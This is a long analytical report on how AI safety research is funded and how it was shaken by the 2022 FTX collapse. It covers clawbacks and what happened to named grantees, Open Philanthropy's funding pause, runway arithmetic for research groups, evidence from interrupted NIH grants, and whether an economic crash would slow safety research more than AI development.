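These four examples are also biased in favour of keeping the shares. A founder whose company fails early never becomes a billionaire donor, so the foundations that exist mostly come from companies that did extremely well. But people remember these examples for their losses, which biases them against keeping the shares. Researchers would have to compare founders who sold early with those who did not, including founders whose companies failed, to find out whether keeping shares usually leads to more giving.

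Even if founders who keep their shares give more in total, a grantee may not benefit from the extra money. The Native American colleges could not use the money Packard had given to others in 1999 to hire science teachers in 2003.

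## The loss of FTX money in 2022

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and within days AI safety research lost one of its largest donors. Fraud caused the loss, as it had caused the closure of the JEHT Foundation. Technology shares were also falling that year, and the field's biggest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had much less money in November than in January.

### Nine months of the Future Fund

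Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX and controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation, his companies' philanthropic arm, launched the Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. Nick Beckstead led the five-person team that ran the fund, according to *Future Fund*, a reference page on the effective altruists' discussion site, EA Forum. In mid-2022 Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, as Sempere noted in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*.

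The Future Fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It did not disclose an endowment, and most of its money came from Bankman-Fried. By June, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters article. It had passed its lower target in about four months. At least 20 researchers at leading universities received grants of more than $100,000 each.

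On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, together with more than a hundred related companies. The same day, the Future Fund's staff announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover Alameda's losses. He denied it, but a jury convicted him a year later.

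Grantees never received money that the fund had promised but not yet paid. The bankrupt companies might also demand back the money it had paid, even after grantees had spent it on salaries and rent. A group halfway through a grant could suffer both losses at once.

### How much of the money was for AI safety

Published totals for FTX's giving differ because they cover different things. The $132 million includes investments as well as grants and stops in June. The EA Forum's page gives a total of around $100 million for the Future Fund's grants. Sempere cites a Forbes figure of $160 million by September for the whole FTX Foundation, and guesses that 50 to 80 percent of it, or $80 million to $128 million, went to longtermist causes, which are concerned mainly with humanity's distant future. AI safety was only one of these causes, which also included pandemic prevention.

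Three AI safety groups whose grants are public together received about $12 million from FTX: $6.5 million for the Center for AI Safety, about $4 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center. The field's total was certainly higher, since many individuals and smaller projects also had grants.

Some totals also include FTX's investment in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues led a $580 million funding round for the company in 2022, and about $500 million of it came from FTX. This is more than forty times the three known grants combined, so including it makes FTX look like a far bigger funder of AI safety research than it was. The money bought shares in a company that develops AI as well as studying its risks. Anthropic kept the cash when FTX failed. The managers of the bankruptcy took over the shares and sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion,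 but laboratories that had depended on Future Fund grants gained nothing from the sale.

### How a bankrupt estate reclaims gifts

In a bankruptcy, the debtor's remaining assets form an estate, which its managers must use for the benefit of the creditors. A clawback is a legal demand by the estate for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. The reasoning is that a company that gives away money it owes is making a gift at its creditors' expense. FTX's creditors were mostly customers who could no longer withdraw their deposits.

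American law gives an estate two main ways to make such a claim. The first, a preference claim, covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which for FTX began in about mid-August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying some creditors ahead of the rest, and the estate does not have to prove bad intentions. But it normally applies to payments on an existing debt, and it was uncertain how well a charitable grant fit that description.

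A fraudulent transfer claim covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The estate can try to show that the debtor meant to cheat its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received too little in return. The second argument suits gifts well, because donors don't expect anything of equal value back. Good faith protects a recipient only if it also gave the debtor value in exchange, and a laboratory's research, however good, does not add to FTX's assets.

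Receiving money through the FTX Foundation, which was not one of the bankrupt companies, gave grantees less protection than some had hoped. An estate can pursue money that passed from a bankrupt company through an intermediary to the final recipient. It usually cannot reclaim what the grantee then paid people for goods or work, because those people gave value in return. A researcher could therefore keep a salary paid from an FTX grant, while the laboratory remained liable for the whole grant.

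Since 1998, American law has protected some charitable gifts from clawbacks, but only if the donor was an individual who did not intend to defraud creditors. Both conditions counted against most FTX grantees.

Estates still have some choice about whom to pursue. A letter demanding money costs almost nothing to send, but a lawsuit can cost more than a small grant is worth. In Madoff's bankruptcy, the trustee did not pursue $84 million from a charitable foundation because the money had gone to charity. Habryka writes in *Habryka's Quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, that the FTX estate told the court it would be uneconomical to sue many small recipients of regranted money.

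A grantee with a binding grant agreement who was still waiting for promised money could try to claim it from the estate as a creditor, alongside FTX's customers and lenders. In November 2022 nobody knew whether anything would be left for such claims, and any payment might come years later, too late to cover the next month's salaries.

The estate had two years to sue. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, an EA Forum post from January 2025, explains that the deadline passed in November 2024 and that the estate apparently did not ask to extend it. American grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to pause the deadline. A demand letter alone does not count as a lawsuit. One recipient in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there is six years, though he thought the risk was more hypothetical than real. Another had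 kept a small grant until the deadline and then donated all of it to global health and poverty charities.

### What happened to named groups

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems follow human intentions, had received $1.25 million from FTX earlier in 2022. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set aside the full amount and said it might reconsider if the customers and creditors were unexpectedly repaid. In 2024 it returned the grant to FTX's estate, less its legal and administrative costs.

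ARC called returning its FTX grant a particularly straightforward decision, because it had not spent most of the money and other donors were willing to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. Effective Ventures US, the legal parent of several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay $22.5 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. One reader of Habryka's thread thought Effective Ventures US had no workable defence against returning the 2022 money and had settled partly so that the FTX estate would drop claims over gifts from 2018 and 2019. Fortune (2023) reported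 that Stanford University had also decided to return its gifts from FTX companies, which totalled about $5.5 million and were largely for pandemic research. An institution of Stanford's size can repay that much without closing anything, but the same sum might exceed a small laboratory's annual budget.

The estate had more difficulty getting information from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reports that the estate spoke with the center by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails with it in early October. On 25 October, the estate asked the court for permission to issue subpoenas, alleging that the center had not responded to requests to account for the money voluntarily. Nover, writing for GZERO Media, also reported that the estate was examining whether it could recover the $6.5 million. FTX had paid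 the center between May and September 2022, so all of the payments fell within the two-year period and some possibly within the 90 days.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a venue for AI safety events, had already spent almost all of its FTX money. Its head, Oliver Habryka, described the consequences in comments on the EA Forum. The grants came to about $4 million and had paid mainly for shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research. Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 to settle, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and reserves. According to Habryka, the estate rejected the offer without making another, and later sued. The lawsuit also asked for a deposit of about $1 million that FTX had paid to an escrow company for a property purchase. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned that money.

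The offer was about 17.5 cents for each dollar of grant money. That looks low from the creditors' side, since Lightcone had got months of useful work out of money that may have belonged to them. But Lightcone could not have paid much more without closing or finding a new donor. Habryka asked Lightcone's two largest funders for money that it could return. Open Philanthropy declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made a grant without saying what it was for, but the amount barely covered Lightcone's existing liabilities. Lightcone was in the red until about the third quarter of 2023.

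Some legal advice made things worse. Habryka spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and every lawyer he interviewed told him not to answer the estate's messages yet. He later thought this advice was a mistake. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the organisation's fundraising appeal in late 2024, asked for about $3 million for the following twelve months and said Lightcone needed support from a broader community than in any previous year.

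The most important factor in all these cases was whether the grantee still had the money. ARC had enough unspent cash to return a grant without harming its own work, whereas Lightcone had spent its grant promptly, as the donor asked.

### Why Open Philanthropy paused new grants

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but in November, within days of the collapse, it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI safety, biosecurity and the effective altruism community. It kept making some urgent grants, honoured its existing commitments and promised to protect its core grantees from serious disruption.

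The pause lasted until about the end of December. Karnofsky (2023) announced its end on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and explained how his staff had set a new funding bar. They ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, by asking which grant they would choose if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and calculated how much it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.

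To decide how much they could afford, they worked out what yearly spending would use up the available capital over 20 to 50 years. If the capital earns a real return of r per year and has to last n years, the calculation is:

Yearly spending as a share of the initial capital = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A funder earning a 5 percent return can spend about 8 percent of its initial capital every year for 20 years, 5.5 percent for 50 years, or a little under 5 percent indefinitely. Karnofsky wrote that spending under the new policy could roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate. That spending was therefore about 4 percent of the capital he had in mind, less than the assumed return. He also assumed that longtermist work would receive 30 to 50 percent of Open Philanthropy's total funding, compared with about 30 percent until then.

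Under the new policy, Open Philanthropy would fund everything in the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth. About 40 percent of its own longtermist grant money from the previous 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70 percent in the top five. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified for funding was 55 percent.

Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, so the 45 percent figure does not mean a budget cut of that size. A funding bar depends on the number of good proposals as well as on the budget. Suppose a funder has $100 million and receives $150 million in good proposals. It can fund two thirds of them. If another donor fails and its grantees submit another $50 million in good proposals, the same $100 million covers only half. Some of the funder's existing grantees then lose support, even though it is spending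 as much as before.

Karnofsky called the ranking a messy, pragmatic exercise that relied heavily on intuition. Some readers asked him to publish it, so that other donors could see which projects Open Philanthropy was likely to drop. Others replied that people would mistake a judgement about one grant for a judgement about a whole organisation. Karnofsky said that he expected to end support for more grantees than usual, though generally with enough notice for them to plan.

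### Emergency help for FTX grantees

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* also invited applications from grantees who had never received their promised FTX money and those who wanted to set money aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and applicants could reuse the proposals they had sent to the Future Fund. But Open Philanthropy judged these applications by the same standard as other longtermist applications, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction.

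A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy should instead promise to cover clawbacks. This might have cost less than replacing every grant, since the estate would probably never sue most grantees. A staff member replied that the organisation did not expect to offer this. Another reader objected that the estate would have more reason to sue, and less reason to settle cheaply, if it knew that a rich funder would cover a grantee's clawback.

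Donors with at least $100,000 to give could contribute to Open Philanthropy's programme or, with the applicants' permission, receive suitable applications from it. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered bridge grants of under $10,000, using money from its staff and individual donors. It soon closed to applications and referred people to Open Philanthropy and SFF, which left much of the funding to the same few funders.

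Smaller funds also had shortages. After FTX collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives many small grants to AI safety researchers, was short about $450,000 a month, according to Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse*, a machine-compiled page. Its sister fund for effective altruist projects was short about $550,000 a month. Together, the gaps come to about $12 million a year, roughly the total of FTX's three known AI safety grants.

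### The fall in Good Ventures' assets

The fall in Meta's shares was another reason for the higher bar. It had reduced the wealth of Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, supplied nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money. Fortune (2022) estimated Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion in November 2022, probably excluding money already in foundations. Berger (2023) wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the assets available to Open Philanthropy lost almost half their value over the year.

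Open Philanthropy still increased its grants, recommending over $650 million in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021. It put its annual giving after 2023 at more than $750 million. Sempere plotted its yearly spending against Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and saw little correlation.

The loss changed Open Philanthropy's plans. At the start of 2022 it had aimed to double its 2021 grants, to about $800 million, and to triple them by 2025. It missed the first target by about $150 million. In mid-2022 it cut its planned allocation to charities recommended by GiveWell by about the same amount, from $500 million to $350 million, so most of the reduction seems to have fallen on global health rather than AI safety. The organisation also dropped its definite targets for 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, somewhat less than the $1.2 billion it had hoped for.

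The increase in 2022 is weak evidence about AI safety funding. Of the additional $250 million, $150 million went to the Regranting Challenge, a competition for programmes at other foundations working mainly on global health and wellbeing. The allocation to GiveWell's charities rose by another $50 million. If both amounts count fully towards 2022, only about $50 million of the increase was left for everything else, including AI safety, biosecurity, science and animal welfare. However, Berger wrote that longtermist grantmaking had expanded significantly that year.

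### Did the field shrink?

The public figures for AI safety funding around the collapse are patchy, and those that exist do not all measure the same thing.

| Year | Future Fund, all causes | Open Philanthropy, all causes | Open Philanthropy, AI safety | SFF, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0 | about $400m | no figure | no figure |
| 2022 | $132m by June | over $650m | no figure | no figure |
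| 2023 | $0 | over $750m | about $46m | $33m |
| 2024 | $0 | no figure | $168m | $41m |

AI safety funding almost certainly grew from 2021 to 2022, because the Future Fund was new and Open Philanthropy was expanding its longtermist grants. It may well have fallen in 2023. The three known FTX grants alone equalled about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's estimated AI safety spending that year, and nothing in the table suggests that other donors replaced all of FTX's money. But the fall is only a plausible guess without a comparable figure for 2022.

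By 2024 the field was growing again. The jump from $46 million to $168 million overstates the growth, because the first figure is an outsider's estimate of spending and the second is Open Philanthropy's count of commitments, which includes field-building. But there was still some growth unless the differences in measurement account for almost three quarters of the $168 million. SFF's total rose too, by about a quarter.

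The loss was much larger when measured against what people had expected in the summer of 2022. The Future Fund had talked of spending up to $1 billion in one year, and Bankman-Fried had seemed rich enough to sustain that for many years. Researchers who left jobs or founded organisations because they expected this money could be worse off even if total funding for the field hardly fell.

### A fraud during an economic expansion

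The field came through 2022 better than many grantees feared that November, but the circumstances were favourable. The failed donor had funded AI safety for only nine months, so most established organisations had recently managed without it. Open Philanthropy, their older and larger supporter, lost almost half its assets but was spending such a small share of them that it did not have to cut its longtermist budget. If Coefficient Giving failed today, the field would lose more than half of the philanthropic money it expects for 2026, and no funder of similar size would remain to invite emergency applications.

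The economy also helped. American unemployment was below 4 percent when FTX collapsed, which made it easier for researchers without grants to find other work. Meta's shares recovered fully in little more than a year, whereas shares fell for almost four years on average in the depressions that Barro and Ursúa studied. A donor can keep grants steady through one bad year and hope for a recovery, as Open Philanthropy did, but each further year of losses makes this harder.

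OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and governments and newspapers soon began discussing AI risk. The attention probably made it easier to raise money for AI safety research. Nobody can tell how quickly the field would have recovered if progress in AI had seemed slow that winter.

Clawbacks are less relevant to an ordinary crash, because nobody has a reason to reclaim past grants from a foundation that loses half its endowment but remains solvent. But an estate does not always need to prove fraud, so grantees could also face claims after an honest donor went bankrupt, for instance one who had borrowed heavily against shares. Such bankruptcies would become more common in a depression. By July 2025, FTX's creditors were getting money back under a plan worth some $16 billion, according to *FTX's Billion-Dollar Lawsuits Linger As Creditors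 Regain Cash* (Wittenberg, 2025). An estate with fewer valuable assets than FTX's would have more reason to pursue charities.

The falling market helped expose the fraud at FTX. Cryptocurrency prices had been falling for a year when FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that it was not there. Madoff's scheme came to light in December 2008 for a similar reason, as investors asked for more cash than he had. Fraud can stay hidden for years while prices rise and few people want their money back. A grantee with one donor vulnerable to a market crash and another vulnerable to fraud may therefore lose both in the same month.

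## What a funding loss does inside a research organisation

When a grant ends, a research organisation can pay its staff only from its reserves and its other income. The time until the money runs out is its runway:

Runway in years = reserves ÷ (yearly spending − remaining income)

A group that spends $12 million a year and has $9 million in reserve can operate for nine months if all its income stops. If half its income remains, it draws $6 million a year from its reserves and can operate for eighteen months.

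A group that hires because it expects a larger grant shortens its runway. Suppose a group with $9 million hires until it spends $18 million a year, and the grant never comes. Its money would then last six months. If it had instead cut its spending to $9 million a year, the money would last a year.

| Yearly spending | Runway with no income | Runway with $6m of income |
|---|---|---|
| $9m, after an early cut | 12 months | 36 months |
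| $12m | 9 months | 18 months |
| $18m, after hiring | 6 months | 9 months |

With $6 million of income left, a 50 percent rise in spending halves the group's runway, because it draws twice as much from its reserves each year. Cutting spending by a quarter doubles the runway. If the group waits six months to make that cut, its money lasts 30 months in total instead of 36.

The formula usually overestimates the runway. Donors may have restricted part of the reserve to one project, and a group that lays off staff still has to cover their notice pay and its own rent. It also can't safely spend money that a bankrupt donor's estate might reclaim, as FTX's did.

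Reserves can also lose value in the same crash that hurts the donors. According to Epoch AI's donor page, *Funders*, Epoch invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch reasons that any gains would come when its work matters most. If the hypothetical group had held a third of its $9 million in Nvidia shares at their October 2026 peak, it would have lost about $1.4 million by 20 November. Its runway without income would have dropped from nine months to about seven and a half.

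### How much two groups depend on their funders

Epoch lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Between June 2022 and October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave it about $47.8 million, or 96 percent of the roughly $50 million in donations with listed amounts. The largest single gift from anyone else was $600,000 from Tallinn. SFF gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026. All other donors with listed amounts gave less than $1 million combined.

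Coefficient has awarded Epoch $68 million over three years. Its latest gift, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of that, so it is probably the first of three yearly instalments. If so, Epoch's finances in 2028 depend more on whether Coefficient pays the remaining instalments than on Epoch's current bank balance.

Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, governments and investors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU's AI Office. It doesn't publish how much it earns from these contracts, but most of its money comes from grants and donations. The contracts with AI companies might shrink in an AI crash, when Epoch would need them most.

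FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses and deception in AI systems, seems better diversified. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal funders behind its commitments for 2025: Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The announcement doesn't break down the $30 million by funder, so one of the five may have promised most of it.

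The five funders are also not fully independent of each other. Coefficient and SFF both draw on Moskovitz's money, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum seems to be winding down its fund. Only Schmidt Sciences clearly has a separate source of money and is still making grants.

FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, set up a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. It had funding commitments before it hired, which is safer than hiring in the hope of a grant. But the new salaries continue after the commitments run out. If doubling the research staff roughly doubles FAR.AI's spending, its reserves will last half as long.

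An independent researcher with a six-month grant has no organisation's reserves to fall back on. Applying for the next grant may take months, so the researcher has to begin applying before the work has produced many results. If the funder says no, there is no employer to move them to another project.

### What organisations cut first

Managers usually start by cutting money they haven't yet promised to anyone, so hiring stops first. American universities did this in March 2025, when the federal government began to withhold research money. The University of Pennsylvania froze hiring on 10 March and cut non-pay spending by 5 percent, according to *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*. By 19 March the University of California had also frozen hiring.

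The Boston Globe surveyed researchers in Massachusetts with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Most of the 367 who replied had delayed hiring, and a third had laid people off, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*.

Training programmes and fellowships are the next easiest to cut. An organisation can cancel next summer's fellowship without laying off staff, and the people who would have applied may never know it was planned. The harm appears years later, when funders have money again but fewer people know how to do the work.

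Groups that rent computers for their experiments can stop renting them quickly. But a laboratory that tests large AI models can do little without computers, and a group that works on theory or policy has hardly any computing to cut. Donors sometimes pay for computing separately, as Coefficient did when it gave Epoch $600,000 for that purpose in July 2026. Epoch may not be free to spend that money on salaries.

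Most organisations try to cut existing staff last, but a large loss forces them to do so anyway because pay is usually the biggest cost. Suppose the group with the $12 million budget spends $8 million on staff, $2 million on computing, $1 million on fellowships and $1 million on rent and other costs. If it loses half its income and ends all its computing and fellowships, it saves $3 million but is still $3 million short. To close the gap without using its reserves, it would have to cut more than a third of its payroll.

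AI safety groups have published little about how they make cuts after losing funding, so the order in which universities usually make them is only a rough guide. A small laboratory with five researchers and no fellows might have to dismiss someone immediately.

### Who loses their job first

People early in their careers tend to be the most exposed to funding losses. Between April and June 2025, Shalev, Nowels and colleagues surveyed 1,904 holders of NIH awards for young scientists (*Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, 2026). Thirty-one percent of postdoctoral researchers, who work on temporary contracts after a doctorate, reported significant disruption to their funding, compared with 17 percent of associate professors.

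New organisations are in a similar position, because they have had little time to build reserves and funders know less about them. In 2009, American foundations mostly kept funding the groups they had long supported.

Foreign researchers who lose their jobs may have to find new ones quickly or leave the country. Holders of the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or another legal basis for staying. An AI safety researcher in that position probably can't wait for a foundation's next grant round.

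AI companies are an obvious next employer for researchers who lose their funding, since they need many of the same skills and can sponsor visas. Some researchers would continue their safety work there, while others would probably help make AI systems more capable. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI safety researchers have moved to AI companies after losing a grant. In a crash centred on AI, these companies might also be laying off staff, which would leave researchers with fewer options.

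### Studies of interrupted research grants

The best evidence on how a funding loss affects research teams comes from the NIH. Its standard grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, lasts four or five years and can then be renewed. Renewals sometimes arrive late, for instance because Congress hasn't settled the budget.

In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used payment records from 31 American universities to compare laboratories whose grants were renewed more than 30 days late with laboratories whose grants were renewed on time. He measured how spending changed in the late group around the date the old grant expired, then subtracted the change in the on-time group. The subtraction removes the decline in spending that usually occurs in both groups as a grant ends.

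Laboratories with only one R01 spent 52 percent less than the comparison group over 16 months, and 96 percent less in the worst month. The gap opened three months before the old grant expired and closed about nine months after. It probably opened early in part because laboratories that already knew of their renewal could spend ahead of it. Most of the fall was in payments to employees, although universities may have kept some of those people on with money that Tham's data didn't cover.

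Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending stable because the NIH was late with one grant and still paying the rest. Because all these grants came from the NIH, the result is not strong evidence for diversifying across funders. An AI safety laboratory with three Coefficient grants that end in different years has the same protection against a late renewal, but much less protection if Coefficient's donors lose most of their wealth.

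The delays weren't random, and the NIH may renew the grants of stronger laboratories first, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect laboratory quality. Tham thinks this is less of a problem for his spending results than for his publication results, which were too imprecise to show whether the delays reduced publications.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed the employees through tax and earnings records. For people in laboratories with a single R01, a funding delay of more than 30 days raised the chance of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 percent. About half of these additional people appear to have left the country permanently.

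Most employees therefore stayed in work in the United States, though not necessarily in research. The three extra departures per hundred people occurred at laboratories whose funding was only delayed. A donor's collapse would probably drive out more people, because they would have no renewal to wait for.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examined larger losses. It compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40 percent with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The sample covered about 18,000 people at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017.

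The cuts reduced a researcher's publications by about 15 percent, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. The chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80 percent, while the chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. The cuts affected only researchers without a recent award, which is more evidence that multi-year grants protect researchers as long as the funder keeps paying.

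Private money replaced part of the loss. In fields with any private funding, that funding rose by 29 percent, and researchers' total funding fell by only 14 percent. But companies often kept rights to the results. More than 40 percent of the patents owned by private organisations belonged to the company that had funded the research. In *The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the study, Babina and colleagues also found that researchers with a larger share of federal money were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

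If AI companies replaced lost donations in the same way, some AI safety researchers could keep working but might publish less, especially about their sponsor's weaknesses. The comparison is loose because patents matter little in AI safety research and its main funders are philanthropists rather than governments.

Foundations are a less certain replacement when many researchers need help at once. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American computing research, cancelled more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion, most of them related to diversity. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that researchers turned to private foundations, which couldn't cope with the number of applicants. Some researchers changed their topic to keep supporting their students. Fear of political attack may also have influenced them, but AI safety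 researchers would have a similar financial reason to choose topics the remaining donors preferred.

### Does restored money bring a team back?

In early 2025 the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants, withdrawing $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Courts later reversed many terminations and Congress kept the agency's budget at about its previous level, but this did not undo all the damage. Scott Delaney lost his job at Harvard after the cuts and now runs a website that tracks terminated grants. In Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?*, he guessed that thousands of people were still out of work.

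Joan Brugge, who studies breast cancer at Harvard, lost seven of her 18 staff while the government withheld her $7 million grant, according to WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026). The government froze the grant in April 2025 and released it in September. Four of the seven went back to school, one joined a health care management company and one was still looking for work. The seventh, a computational biologist who had helped build the laboratory's tool for analysing cells, left the country and began a doctorate in Switzerland.

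Brugge raised enough private money to restore two of the positions for at least a year, but applicants were wary. She stopped considering people from abroad because she couldn't afford a new $100,000 visa fee. The administration had also barred Harvard researchers from applying for new multi-year grants, and by the time a judge lifted the ban she had missed the deadline for renewal. She was spending about half her time looking for money, reassuring her staff and following the news about further cuts.

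Sean Eddy, a Harvard computational biologist, had more than a dozen people working for him and lost almost all of them after the NIH ended his grant. He told Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) that the loss had set his laboratory back a decade. At 60, he thought he probably couldn't recover. He would have liked a younger scientist to take over the laboratory, but Harvard had frozen hiring.

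Some projects can't restart even with the same people. The North Carolina team behind *Reengaging Rural Research Participants After Two Decades* was trying to find people who had taken part in a study twenty years earlier. The NIH ended the grant just as recruitment was speeding up. A lawsuit restored six months of funding, which the team used to close the project. Timing also matters in AI safety research, since evaluating a model is most useful before its release.

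Journalists look for dramatic cases, so laboratories that recovered quietly get less attention. Tham's finding that spending caught up within about nine months helps correct this bias. But he measured spending, and a laboratory can return to its old budget with new staff who still have to learn the work.

People may also leave because they no longer trust the funding. In the survey by Shalev and colleagues, 42 percent of respondents had experienced some funding disruption, but 70 percent felt less likely to continue in research than a year earlier. Only about a third of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Many of those who felt less likely to continue will probably stay. Still, the answers suggest a threatened cut can make people consider leaving before they lose any money.

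Their doubts were reasonable, because funding didn't return to normal when the budget was restored. Through early July 2026 the NIH was awarding money about 42 days behind its average pace for 2021 to 2024, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). That is an agency-wide average, so some laboratories waited much longer.

Brugge's grant was frozen for about five months. A laboratory with six months of unrestricted reserves could have kept paying all 18 people until the funding resumed. But its head would have had to start spending those reserves in April, without knowing whether the grant would be restored.

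## Whether safety research would lose more than AI development

A shock that ends safety researchers' grants may also slow AI development at the companies whose systems they study. AI development here means the work and spending that make AI systems more capable, including spending on chips and data centres. If development slows, safety researchers have more years to work before dangerous systems arrive, but the extra years help only if enough researchers still have jobs. The question is whether the field would finish more or less work before those systems arrive than it would have without the shock.

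### Three ways to measure the loss

Whether safety research would lose more than AI development can depend on the measure used: the amount of safety work done each year, the ratio of that work to development spending, or the total completed before dangerous systems arrive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world spends $2 billion a year on safety research and $800 billion on AI development, and that dangerous systems are five years away. A crash then cuts safety spending by 40 percent and development spending by 50 percent, and delays the dangerous systems by two years.

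| | No crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending per year | $2.0bn | $1.2bn |
| Development spending per year | $800bn | $400bn |
| Safety spending per $1,000 of development | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Years until dangerous systems arrive | 5 | 7 |
| Safety work completed by then | $10.0bn | $8.4bn |

The ratio improves by a fifth, but the field completes 16 percent less work. At $1.2 billion a year, it would need a delay of three years and four months, rather than two years, to complete as much as before.

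The result also depends on how long the cut lasts. If safety spending returned to $2 billion after three years but the two-year delay remained, the total would be $11.6 billion, more than without the crash. On this measure, a short funding gap followed by a long slowdown in AI would help safety research.

Dollars are a crude measure of research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that slower growth was probably good for "friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe for humanity. He thought safety work depended more on insights that build on one another, while AI development could more easily be divided among many people and use brute computing power. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to his post, explains that on this view a faster economy puts safety work at a disadvantage.

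If Yudkowsky is right, losing years hurts safety research more than losing staff. Suppose yearly progress rises only with the square root of spending. A 40 percent cut then slows progress by 23 percent, and in seven years the field gets 8 percent further than it would have got in five years on a full budget, so the same crash helps slightly. Nobody has measured how progress in safety research depends on spending. Yudkowsky's argument is also weaker than it was in 2013, because much of the field now runs experiments on existing models, which many teams can do at once.

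### How much time a slowdown would buy

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how AI progress would respond to slower growth in computing power. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used to train a system and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Companies improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computers. Computing power therefore drives progress in both ways, and the model reduces to:

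Growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

The constant c is estimated from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

AI development is more fragile than its enormous budgets suggest. AI companies have to keep adding computers quickly to maintain their pace, whereas a safety laboratory can carry on with the same budget as last year. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that exponential growth rate halved, computing power would still grow about 2.2-fold a year, but time horizons that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

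The model gives a simple test for the total amount of safety work. Let s be the share of yearly safety work that survives a crash, and g the share of computing power's growth rate that survives. The time until dangerous systems arrive is then 1/g times as long, so:

Safety work completed, compared with no crash = s ÷ g

The field gains if the share of safety work that survives, s, is larger than the share of growth that survives, g. If both are one half, the total does not change.

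Whitfill and colleagues also used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI agents would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80 percent reliability was seven years. A financial crash could cause a longer or shorter delay than this gradual slowdown.

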